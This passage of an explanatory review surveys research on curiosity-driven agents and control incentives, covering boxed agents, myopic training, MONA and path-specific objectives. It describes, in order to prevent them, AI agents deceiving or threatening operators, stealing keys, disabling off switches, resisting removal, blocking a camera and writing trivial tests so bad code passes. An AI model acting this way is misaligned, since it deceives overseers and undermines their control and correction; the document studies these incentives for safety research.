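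Their remedy is to make hypotheses less probable if they need a lot of memory. Each hypothesis is a program that simulates the world. During an episode, the program can use only ℓ cells of working memory, but between episodes it can also use an unlimited store. Its prior probability includes the factor

β^(ℓ + log₂ S)

where S is the program's number of internal states and β lies between 0 and 1. With β at 0.01, ten extra cells make a hypothesis 10²⁰ times less probable. If the reward is what the operator types, the program needs to simulate only the room during an episode, and can catch up on the rest of the world afterwards. If outside events can change the reward, it has to simulate those events before it can output the reward, which should take more memory.

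The proof depends on that last step. Cohen and colleagues assume that if a sufficiently accurate hypothesis makes the reward depend on what BoMAI's current actions cause outside, it needs more memory than the true hypothesis. They also assume that the true hypothesis is among BoMAI's hypotheses and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

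Their evidence for the memory assumption comes from ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. The widest layer of that network had 8 to 24 units in tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two tasks with 24 variables. They call this evidence preliminary. It compares separate tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room. The assumption must also hold for every accurate hypothesis, which can't be established by showing that tasks with more variables tended to need larger networks.

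"Unambitious in the limit" therefore describes BoMAI's eventual behaviour. If a designer will accept a risk of one in a thousand, some value of β is small enough that, with at least 99.9 per cent probability, BoMAI reaches an episode after which it never again sees a benefit in influencing the outside world. The theorem doesn't specify when that episode comes, and it doesn't cover earlier ones. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the world outside. Nobody can test this directly, because BoMAI needs far too much computation to run.

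The room also means that a curious version of BoMAI could learn only from the operator and whatever the operator brought in. The agent would still have a reason to gain access to things inside the room, for example by getting the key to a locked filing cabinet the operator had brought in.

### Manipulating the operator

The operator is inside the box, so BoMAI does have a reason to influence the operator. It earns reward for a convincing research proposal whether or not the proposal is correct. It also has a reason to keep the door shut. For example, if the operator smelled smoke and asked whether to leave, BoMAI might earn the most reward by answering no.

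Cohen and colleagues reply that deception of this kind isn't catastrophic, so people can find it and adjust the system. If a convincing proposal fails in the laboratory, the operators understand the problem better. After BoMAI makes a new proposal, they can spend the next episode asking for the best argument against it. Another suggestion is to put two agents in the room to argue opposite sides, with both losing if the door opens early.

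A more serious objection is that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it full reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. They also doubt that worldwide catastrophe would be its most credible threat.

That answer works best when the operator recognises the threat. An operator who left the room believing something false might act on it or persuade others of it. BoMAI would have no reason to choose an idea because it would spread, but an idea chosen to persuade the operator might spread anyway.

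A program would calculate the curiosity reward, so the operator's approval would not in itself increase the agent's reward. The agent would instead benefit if the operator stayed in the room and answered its questions.

### When training looks further ahead than the agent

Giving an agent a short horizon doesn't guarantee that it will behave short-sightedly. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

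| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should therefore always defect, which earns −1/2 per step, even though constant cooperation would earn 0.

With ordinary training, the agents nearly always learned to defect. The researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had a discount factor of 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate. One reason was that learners that usually cooperated had put themselves in a better position by the time the program compared scores.

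Even without this selection, an agent could learn to cooperate. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly gets a reward of −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so it can credit the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

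Selection could undo one-step curiosity in the same way. Among 100 copies of the robot that is indifferent about the key, on average 25 take it at the second step and finish with four bits, more than any of the others. If the designer kept the 20 that had learned the most, all 20 would normally come from that group. Any parameter differences that had led them to take the key would pass to the next generation.

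Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. This brought cooperation close to its usual low level in most versions of the test, though it still reached 20 per cent in one. It didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the system better at predicting what readers would click and also sped up changes in their interests and in who used the service. A designer who wants a short horizon therefore has to apply it to the choice between trained versions as well as to each agent's reward.

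### Foresight from an overseer

An agent with a short horizon can still do useful long-term work if someone else judges where its actions are likely to lead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their version of this "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent tries to maximise

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

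Suppose that picking up the key in the records office immediately yields 0.1 bits. If the supervisor objects and sets rᴬ at −1, the robot waits. If the supervisor wants the archive read and sets rᴬ at 3, the robot takes the key, even though it plans only one step ahead. But if the supervisor instead waited and awarded a point for each fact the robot then read, taking the key could again be worth three points because of what the robot would learn later, and the original incentive would return.

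Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive over the current state, the current reward and the overseer's current approval, but not over later states or rewards. The agent could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

The researchers tested MONA on three tasks in which an agent could cheat over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write valid but very simple tests, such as ones where the correct output was always the same, so bad programs passed. With MONA, the model got a lower measured score, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

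The second task was to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject them from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the model's performance. The model hinted at nationality again when the researchers based MONA's approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it.

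In the third task, an agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the data that the original team released:

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
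| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval was calculated from how well an agent could do by following the intended plan. Real overseers can seldom calculate this, so Heath trained simple classifiers to estimate whether an action was part of the intended behaviour or of cheating. The resulting agents didn't cheat, but they seldom completed the task either. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't establish that learned approval is safe.

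Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead agents planned in the grid, and those that planned further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to perform well. A designer with a poor overseer may therefore have to let the agent plan further ahead, which restores some of the incentive that MONA removes.

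MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues thought in early 2025 that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, because people could still detect and correct most cheating. The case for MONA has since become stronger. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, reports that agents often write fixed answers to automated tests or exploit the tests themselves.

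Much current research aims for longer horizons instead. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, describes how researchers reward individual steps because a single reward at the end of a long task provides too little guidance. These rewards don't make an agent myopic if training adds them up over the whole task.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) examines when choosing the action with the highest such total still leads to the best final outcome. It does so reliably only if every action with the highest total leads to that outcome. Potential-based shaping is one way to ensure this. It adds intermediate rewards without changing which actions are best, so if taking the supervisor's key was one of the best actions before shaping, it still is afterwards.

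### How much a greedy learner misses

A greedy algorithm always takes the action with the largest immediate benefit. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) identified a condition under which a greedy algorithm does nearly as well as a far-sighted one. The condition is that the objective is adaptive submodular, meaning that the expected benefit of an action never increases as the agent observes more. For example, a new sensor adds less to the observed area when many sensors are already nearby.

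If the objective has this property and further observations never reduce its expected value, a greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best expected value for the same number of actions. Suppose the best plan uses k actions. At each step, some available action is expected to close at least 1/k of the gap between the current value and the best value, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, the expected gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original. With five actions, that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least 67 per cent of the best expected value.

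Information gain meets the condition only in some settings. *BALAR* (2026) describes a system that asks users the question with the highest expected information gain. The system gets at least 63 per cent of the information available from the best fixed set of questions, provided the answers are independent of one another given the truth. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, a 2023 paper on choosing which measurements to take, reports that greedy selection works well on many real datasets.

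The condition fails when two observations are worth more together than separately. Suppose there is a coin under each of two cups, each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the robot wants to know only whether the coins match. Looking under one cup tells it nothing about whether they match, but looking under the other cup then gives the complete answer. The first look has therefore raised the value of the second from zero to one bit.

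*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that greedy information gain can require on the order of n / log n times as many tests as the best policy when an agent needs to know only which group contains the true hypothesis, where n is the number of hypotheses. When the agent must identify the exact hypothesis and the tests have no noise, greedy information gain is close to the best that any efficient method can guarantee.

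Their solution keeps the one-step horizon but changes the measure. It considers every pair of hypotheses from different groups and rewards a test for each pair in which it rules out at least one hypothesis. The two coins have four possible arrangements, two that match and two that don't, which makes four such pairs. Looking under the first cup rules out half the arrangements, including at least one in three of the four pairs. The look therefore earns an immediate reward even though it gives no information about whether the coins match. This measure is adaptive submodular, so an agent can recover some of the learning missed by one-step information gain, without planning further ahead.

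The new measure gives a one-step robot no more reason to take the key, because taking a key it knows to be genuine rules out no hypotheses. Taking the key only makes later readings possible, raising the value of trying to read a fact from zero to one bit. That increase violates the condition for the 63 per cent guarantee. A one-step robot that leaves the key alone learns one of a possible four bits, or 25 per cent.

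### A combination lock

The same limitation can prevent useful exploration that nobody objects to. Suppose a robot's owner wants it to open a safe and see what is inside. The lock has two buttons. Ten correct presses in a row open the safe, but one wrong press resets the lock.

The robot already knows the combination, so it learns nothing until the last press. If it presses buttons at random until the opening comes within its horizon, the average number of presses is as follows:

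| Presses the robot can plan ahead | Average presses to open the safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 10 | 10 |

For a combination of 20 presses, a robot that planned only one press ahead would need more than a million on average.

If the robot doesn't know the combination but can see whether each press was correct, it has a reason to continue at first, because the first press at each position gives it one bit of information. But after its first mistake it has to start again with presses whose results it already knows, and a one-step robot has no reason to repeat them. A robot that planned ahead would repeat them and open the safe after an average of 37.5 presses.

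Many scientific projects similarly require months of building an instrument before it produces any data. One-step curiosity gives no value to this preparation or to taking a forbidden key. An overseer can distinguish the two by approving only the preparation. If the owner approves each correct press, a robot with a one-step horizon can open the safe in ten presses.

Approval works only for steps that the overseer recognises as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players initially thought it was a mistake, and an agent that depended on their approval would probably never have learned to play it.

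## Taking the reward for control out of the objective

A short horizon removes the reward for taking the supervisor's key, but it also removes the reward for slow work that nobody objects to, such as opening a safe for its owner. A designer could instead use a long horizon and withhold only the reward the robot earns through control. To do that, the designer has to trace how each action leads to reward.

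### Incentives in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, trace these routes with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a decision node represents a choice the agent makes, a utility node represents something it tries to maximise, and a chance node represents any other variable. An arrow means one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means the agent can observe the variable the arrow starts from before it chooses.

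A variable has value of information if the agent could expect more utility by observing it before deciding. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather forecast has value of information for him, but whether his newspaper has arrived does not. A reward for information gain does not depend on whether the information is useful in this way.

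Mr Jones would also benefit from controlling the weather, but nothing he does affects it. Similarly, a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out, even if it has no way to bring that about. An instrumental control incentive is narrower, because it covers only variables that the agent can influence. Everitt and colleagues define it by imagining that the agent's decision affects one variable, X, separately from everything else. The agent has the incentive if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

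E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the agent's total utility, and U(X_d) is what U would be if X took the value it has under d while everything else followed the agent's actual decision.

In a diagram with a single decision, this incentive is possible if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. Without such a chain, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility.

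If the robot in the records office chooses its whole five-step plan at the start, its diagram contains this chain:

plan → key → what the robot reads → beliefs → information gain

A second chain goes straight from the plan to what the robot reads, because the robot can look through the window without the key. The key lies on the first chain, so the robot can have an incentive to control it. It does have one, because each of the six plans that yield four bits would yield less if the key stayed on its hook while the robot carried out the rest of the plan. Five of them include a look through the window and would still yield one bit, and the sixth would yield nothing.

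The criterion also picks out the robot's readings and beliefs, which is correct because a designer who wants a curious robot wants it to influence those. But the criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, because the chain looks the same whether the key is worth three bits or a thousandth of a bit.

The theorem about MONA in the previous section relies on the same criterion. MONA cuts every chain from the current action to later rewards, whereas a more selective method would cut only the chains that pass through the key.

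### Barging past a person

Everitt and colleagues describe a way to remove the reward for control from a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has an incentive to manipulate opinions. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

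A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) illustrates the effect. Suppose the system suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click a post about cats half the time. They click a first post about pandas only 40 per cent of the time, but if they do, their opinion changes and they click every later panda post. Five panda posts yield 2 clicks on average, compared with 0.97 for five cat posts. If the system has to assume that the user's opinion of pandas never changes, it predicts only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows the cat posts.

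Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers would struggle to specify a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Let Z be the delicate variables, a the action the agent is considering, and ā a default action. The path-specific objective is, apart from a constant,

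E[U(a, Z(ā))]

This is the utility the agent would get from action a if the delicate variables turned out as they would have after the default action. The agent still gets credit for everything else it affects.

In the main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking the path, which runs beside a river. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path.

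An ordinary agent barges the person aside, takes the short way and earns 10 in total. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. A large enough penalty for barging would also work here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

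If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes barged into the person by accident and then deliberately took the cleared path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this adaptability desirable in many cases. But the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

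Their second test used the simulated news service in which Krueger and colleagues' remedy for hidden incentives had failed. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers protected users' preferences but not their loyalty to the service, since a service may reasonably earn loyalty by making good recommendations. They applied the protection to the scores used to decide which recommenders to copy.

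Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less than with ordinary training. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The method removed the reward for changing people's tastes, but preferences still drifted because showing people articles changed their tastes anyway. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were completely random.

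### A key that earns nothing

Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss curiosity, but the records office can illustrate how their method would apply to it. Suppose the designer protects the key and the default is to wait. The reward for each plan is then the information the robot would have gained if the key had stayed on its hook.

| Plan | Bits the robot would learn | Bits it would earn |
|---|---|---|
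| Look, then wait | 1 | 1 |
| Take the key, then read four facts | 4 | 0 |
| Look, take the key, then read three facts | 4 | 1 |

The robot can't earn more than one bit, so it looks through the window and has no reason to do anything else. It forgoes the three extra bits it could have learned. As with one-step curiosity, it is indifferent to whether it takes the key after looking, so the designer should add a small penalty, such as 0.01 bits, to make it wait.

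Now suppose the supervisor opens the archive unprompted after the second step. The archive would have been open even if the robot had waited, so reading earns reward again. The robot can look once and read three facts, for four bits, and taking the key would add nothing. Whether it earns these bits depends on how the designer sets the baseline, meaning the values that the calculation gives to the protected variable (here, whether the archive is open).

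| Baseline for the archive | If the robot opened it by accident | If the supervisor opened it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| As it is now | Reading pays | Reading pays |
| As it was at the start of the day | Reading doesn't pay | Reading doesn't pay |
| As it would be if the robot had waited all day | Reading doesn't pay | Reading pays |

The agent in the barging example could benefit from its own accident because it used the first baseline. The third baseline suits the records office best, but to use it, the designer must be able to predict what the supervisor would have done.

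The same calculation can protect an off switch. If the designer calculates the reward as if the switch still worked, disabling it earns the agent nothing. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a related method called causal indifference. The agent prepares both for receiving a shutdown instruction and for not receiving one, but ignores any effect its actions have on which happens.

Protecting the key can also make a robot more willing to ask for help. If the supervisor reads out a fact for only half of the robot's requests, asking yields just three bits on average, so an ordinary curious robot takes the key. If the key is protected, taking it earns nothing extra, so the robot asks the supervisor instead.

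But the robot might now benefit from deceiving the supervisor. Suppose it can spend one step inventing an emergency, after which the supervisor answers every request. One look, one lie and three requests would yield four bits, compared with an expected three bits without the lie. To remove this incentive, the designer would have to protect the supervisor's willingness to answer as well. The reward would then be calculated as if the supervisor still answered half the requests, so lying would reduce the robot's expected reward to 2.5 bits.

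### What the designer has to protect

Each extra route to the archive creates the same problem. If the designer protects only the key, and the robot can unscrew the door's hinges in two steps, it can still earn three bits. Protecting the variable for whether the archive is open covers both routes. But it also removes the reward for asking the supervisor to open the door, because the robot's request would change that variable too. A designer who wants to allow the request but not the theft has to distinguish between them in the diagram.

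Even a variable that the designer has named may go unprotected if the agent's model relies on a substitute for it. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players so that they will buy expensive weapons. A beginner who loses to someone with a flashy mace comes to overrate maces, and also learns how to use one. Suppose the designers program the game to predict purchases as if the beginner's opinion of maces hadn't changed. It can predict them just as well from what the beginner has learned about using a mace, so it may go on choosing the same opponents. The data can't correct this, because they include no beginner who has learned to use a mace without coming to overrate it.

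Similarly, a robot may have seen the archive door open only when it held the key. If its world model predicts successful reading from the open door, and treats the door as a separate result of its actions, then pretending that it never took the key does not change that prediction. The designer could address this by showing the robot some days when the supervisor opens the door.

In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the developers of the diagrams agreed that an agent without a control incentive can still influence a variable as a side effect. They added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clear. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader "impact incentive" that includes side effects, and the definition in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also covers them.

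A curious robot could jam the archive door while hurrying to the window, or knock the off switch from the wall, and the path-specific objective would neither reward nor penalise the accident. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, and the delicate variables in the news service were not stable. A separate penalty for changing the surroundings might prevent some accidents, but it would also discourage useful experiments.

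The act of seizing control can also be informative. If the key might be a dummy, as in the earlier example, the robot would learn 0.1 bits by picking it up, without reading the archive. If the designer has removed only the reward for information gained through the archive, the robot still earns 0.1 bits for taking the key, which outweighs a penalty of 0.01. It might also learn something from how the supervisor reacts to the theft. To remove these incentives, the designer would have to stop rewarding the robot for anything it learns by taking the key, including facts about the key itself.

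Some experiments consist entirely of changing a variable, such as setting the lamp by coin toss to find out whether it controls the fan. If the designer protects the lamp, the reward is calculated as if the lamp had gone on and off as usual, so the robot gets no reward for the experiment. If the designer protected everything the robot could change, the robot would be rewarded only for observation. Presumably the designer should protect the supervisor's key and leave the lamp unprotected, but the mathematics of information gain doesn't distinguish between them. According to Farquhar and colleagues, choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

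### Calculating a world that never happened

The designer also has to calculate what would have happened to the protected variables. Suppose the supervisor sometimes opens the archive on seeing the robot near the door. To score a plan in which the robot goes to the door, the designer has to work out what the robot would see from the doorway if the supervisor acted as though the robot had stayed away. No experiment can put the robot in both places at once, so, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. The designer can calculate them in a simulator. Without one, further assumptions may make it possible to approximate them.

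This is especially difficult for a curious agent, because its simulator is likely to be a world model it is still learning. Early in training, the model may not represent locks or supervisors at all, so it can't be used to work out which rewards depend on them. The designer could supply that part of the model by hand, but would then need to know in advance how the agent might gain control. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires known causal relationships and that diagrams can't easily represent relationships that change over time. They add that some of the arrows in the diagrams follow from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective.

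### Agents that learn their goals in training

Cutting a chain in the diagram changes what training rewards, but the trained agent may still behave as if the chain were there. Many agents learn from a second network, called a critic, that scores their actions. *Incentives from a causal perspective* points out that the critic learns to predict the real reward, so such an agent can act as if it wants to control the world even though its own reward is only the critic's score. If a designer trained the critic on everything the robot actually learned, the critic would give taking the key a high score, so the path-specific calculation has to apply to the critic too.

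*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but one lemma applies to any goal. If two goals favour the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that accepts any agent that performs optimally on the training cases may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

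For example, a designer might train the robot only in offices where the key is out of reach. There, a robot that wants to learn as much as possible would behave exactly like one that values only what it can learn without taking control. The two would behave differently the first time they found an unguarded key. Including unguarded keys in training would rule out that mistake, but the robots might still behave differently if training left out some other form of control. The lemma shows that the robot could end up with the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

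MONA is the main application of work on control incentives to training language models. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed it, tested it on models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They caution that it removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. If developers have also given a model a character, it may pursue schemes that the training doesn't reward.

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) instead uses the diagrams to guide a language model's decisions while it works. When a coding agent receives a script, for example, the diagram shows how running or rejecting the script would affect helpfulness and safety. This may help the agent notice a risk, but it doesn't change what training has rewarded.

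*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, offers a way to check whether an incentive has gone. Its tasks use documents, deadlines and blocked official routes to make a shortcut tempting, without the prompt suggesting it. In two variants, the agent is allowed to take the same kind of action, but the action helps with the task in only one. A similar test for a curious agent would place a key it is allowed to take beside an archive, and tell it whether the archive is full or empty. An ordinary curious agent should take the key more often when the archive is full. If the path-specific objective has worked, the agent should take the key equally often in both cases.

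## Using curiosity in early training and then removing it

The path-specific objective corrects a curiosity reward that the agent keeps for as long as it runs. A simpler plan is to give the reward only while the agent is learning how the world works. After that, the robot in the records office would get no reward for reading an unread file, so it would take the key only if it had another reason to.

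### Why a beginner might need the drive

Byrnes argues for this plan in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, where he treats innate curiosity as a way to get learning started. He thinks a system that already knows a good deal about the world and itself probably doesn't need an innate curiosity drive. If it is trying to invent a better solar cell, it will look for new information, and even for surprises, because it has learned that they help with inventing things. A system that knows nothing can't reason this way. On its first day, the robot doesn't know that keys open doors or that files contain useful information.

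Some evidence supports using curiosity early in training. Curiosity rewards helped agents with games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and people seem to be born curious. Byrnes also argues that the drive can "probably" be removed later, but doesn't support this with an experiment. The January 2026 revision didn't change either claim. Both claims are about a system that learns from scratch. A system that started with a world model learned from recordings would already have information about keys, so it might need a shorter curious phase, or none.

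Byrnes also worries that curiosity alone would be undirected. A curious system might endlessly simulate Rule 110, a simple rule for repeatedly updating a row of on-or-off cells based on each cell and its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so its patterns never run out. Or the system might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology.

How serious this problem is depends on the reward. An ideal agent rewarded for information gain already knows everything that follows from a rule it knows, so running Rule 110 earns it zero bits. A real network rewarded for learning progress can keep earning reward from Rule 110 as it gets better at predicting the rows. Clouds could occupy either agent.

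As a remedy, Byrnes suggests adding another innate drive, to pay attention to people, language or technology. The human brainstem seems to do something like this by drawing a newborn's attention to faces and speech. A programmer would need only a classifier that detects speech reasonably well, and this drive too might be necessary only at first. But rewarding a robot for listening to people would give it a new incentive to get a key to whichever room they talk in.

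### Exploring first and planning later

Reward-free exploration is a formal version of this plan, which Chi Jin and colleagues studied in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The agent first explores without any task. It is then given a task reward and must find a good policy using only the data it has already collected. The aim is to guarantee that the same data will be enough for every possible task reward.

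For each state of the world in turn, Jin and colleagues' algorithm rewards the agent only for reaching that state, so that the agent visits it as much as possible. In the records office, if "holding the key" and "inside the archive" are states, each will at some point be the robot's only goal. The exploration phase then rewards access more directly than information gain does.

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaces the list of targets with a search for the experience that would most improve the agent's estimates, whatever the policy and whatever the reward. Later work reduced the amount of exploration further. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one method needs a number of episodes that grows roughly as

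(SAH / ε²) × (S + log(1/δ))

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode. ε is the most by which the resulting policy may fall short of the best one, and δ is the chance that this guarantee fails. With 4 actions, 20 steps, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, the formula gives about 22 million for 50 states and about 84 million for 100. It leaves out constants and some logarithms, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison. Doubling the number of states nearly quadruples the exploration needed. A designer who wants a robot ready for any task therefore has to leave the exploration reward on for a long time.

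The same method gives an action a bonus of 1/n when the agent has tried it n times in a given state, while older methods used 1/√n. After 100 tries, the bonus is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Exploration rewards often fade like this without anyone removing them, and a robot that has read the whole archive gains no information from the key even with the drive still on. Removing the drive still matters for whatever the robot hasn't learned yet.

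*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Ramanan Sekar and colleagues, 2020) applied the two-phase design to agents that see through a camera. Its agent, Plan2Explore, trains several small models alongside its world model to predict what will happen one step ahead, and its reward is how much their predictions differ. Suppose five of them predict that a push will swing the study door by 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 degrees. The variance of these predictions is 800, so the agent gets a large reward for pushing the door. After enough pushes the predictions match, and the reward falls to zero. The reward for watching television static also disappears, because the models all learn to predict the same average grey.

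The disagreement approximates expected information gain, and the agent plans towards places where it expects to gain information, instead of reaching them by chance. Sekar and colleagues tested the system on 20 control tasks, giving it images but no rewards while it explored. It achieved the best results for self-supervised agents at the time, both on tasks it attempted with no further practice and on tasks where it had a little practice. Research on this kind of planning continues. *EpicWorldModel* (2026), for example, combines exploration with planning in a learned world model.

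So a world model learned through curiosity can be used for tasks that nobody had chosen when the agent was exploring. The 20 tasks don't show what happens to control-seeking, since they tested skill.

### What a separate explorer passes on

A designer can go further and use two agents. An explorer receives the curiosity reward and collects data, and a second agent learns from that data. The designer then deletes the explorer. The second agent never receives a curiosity reward, so it can't acquire habits directly from one. Rhinehart and colleagues used a separate exploration policy in this way to collect data for their world model.

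Whether the new agent acquires the explorer's preferences indirectly depends on what it learns from the explorer's records. If it learns to imitate the explorer, and the explorer always went for the key first, it will go for the key first too. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned a whole routine of experiments by imitation. If the designer uses the records only to train a world model, and then trains a fresh policy inside that model, the new agent learns where the key hangs and what it opens without acquiring the explorer's preferences.

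The explorer still has every incentive that a curious agent has, including an incentive to prevent its own removal. If it knows that its reward will end after the second step and that it will then sit idle, its present reward gives it the same reason to prevent this as to prevent the shutdown in the records office. The designer can avoid this by making the exploration phase a separate episode, so that the explorer counts no reward after it ends.

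### The key without a curiosity reward

Another reward has to replace the curiosity reward. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes points out that MuZero, a game-playing program, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. After the curiosity reward is removed, the agent's incentives depend on the replacement.

Suppose the supervisor now gives the robot a form to fill in, with one point for each correct answer. The robot has five steps, as before, and filling in the form takes none of them. It guesses the answer for any fact it hasn't read, and these guesses are right half the time.

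| Facts the form asks about | Points without the key | Points with the key | Value of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one at the window | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The one at the window and one in the archive | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All five | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The key was worth three bits to the curious robot, whatever information the form required. With curiosity removed, the key is worth something only when the task needs the archive. This is an improvement because the supervisor can identify those tasks and open the archive for them. But the incentive returns with any task that needs locked information, and a broad task such as inventing a better solar cell may need a lot of it.

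In the same post, Byrnes argues more generally that systems tend to seek resources and options when they have preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, because the investment then has time to pay off. He doesn't think every possible motivation has this effect, but he expects a system with no such preferences to achieve little and lose out to systems that have them. If he is right, systems that are good at pursuing distant goals could best do without a curiosity drive, but they also have the most reason to seek resources and options.

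### Habits that outlast their reward

A robot might also keep taking keys when they are no use to it. The Price equation gives a way to think about this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives it for one step of training:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Let s be 1 for a run in which the robot takes the key and 0 for any other run, so that T is the share of runs in which it does. The ratio ω is the probability of a run after the update divided by its probability before. The last term is zero here because s has the same value for a given run whichever version of the robot produced it.

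Suppose the robot takes the key in half its runs. Under the curiosity reward, an update makes those runs 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance between taking the key and this multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so key-taking rises to 60 per cent. The designer then switches to a task that doesn't involve the key. If taking it neither helps nor hurts, the expected covariance under the new reward is zero, and the rate stays near 60 per cent. If taking the key wastes a little time, so that an update makes those runs 0.95 times as likely, the rate falls to 57 per cent. Removing the curiosity reward stops the habit from growing, but training tends to reduce the habit only if it lowers the new reward.

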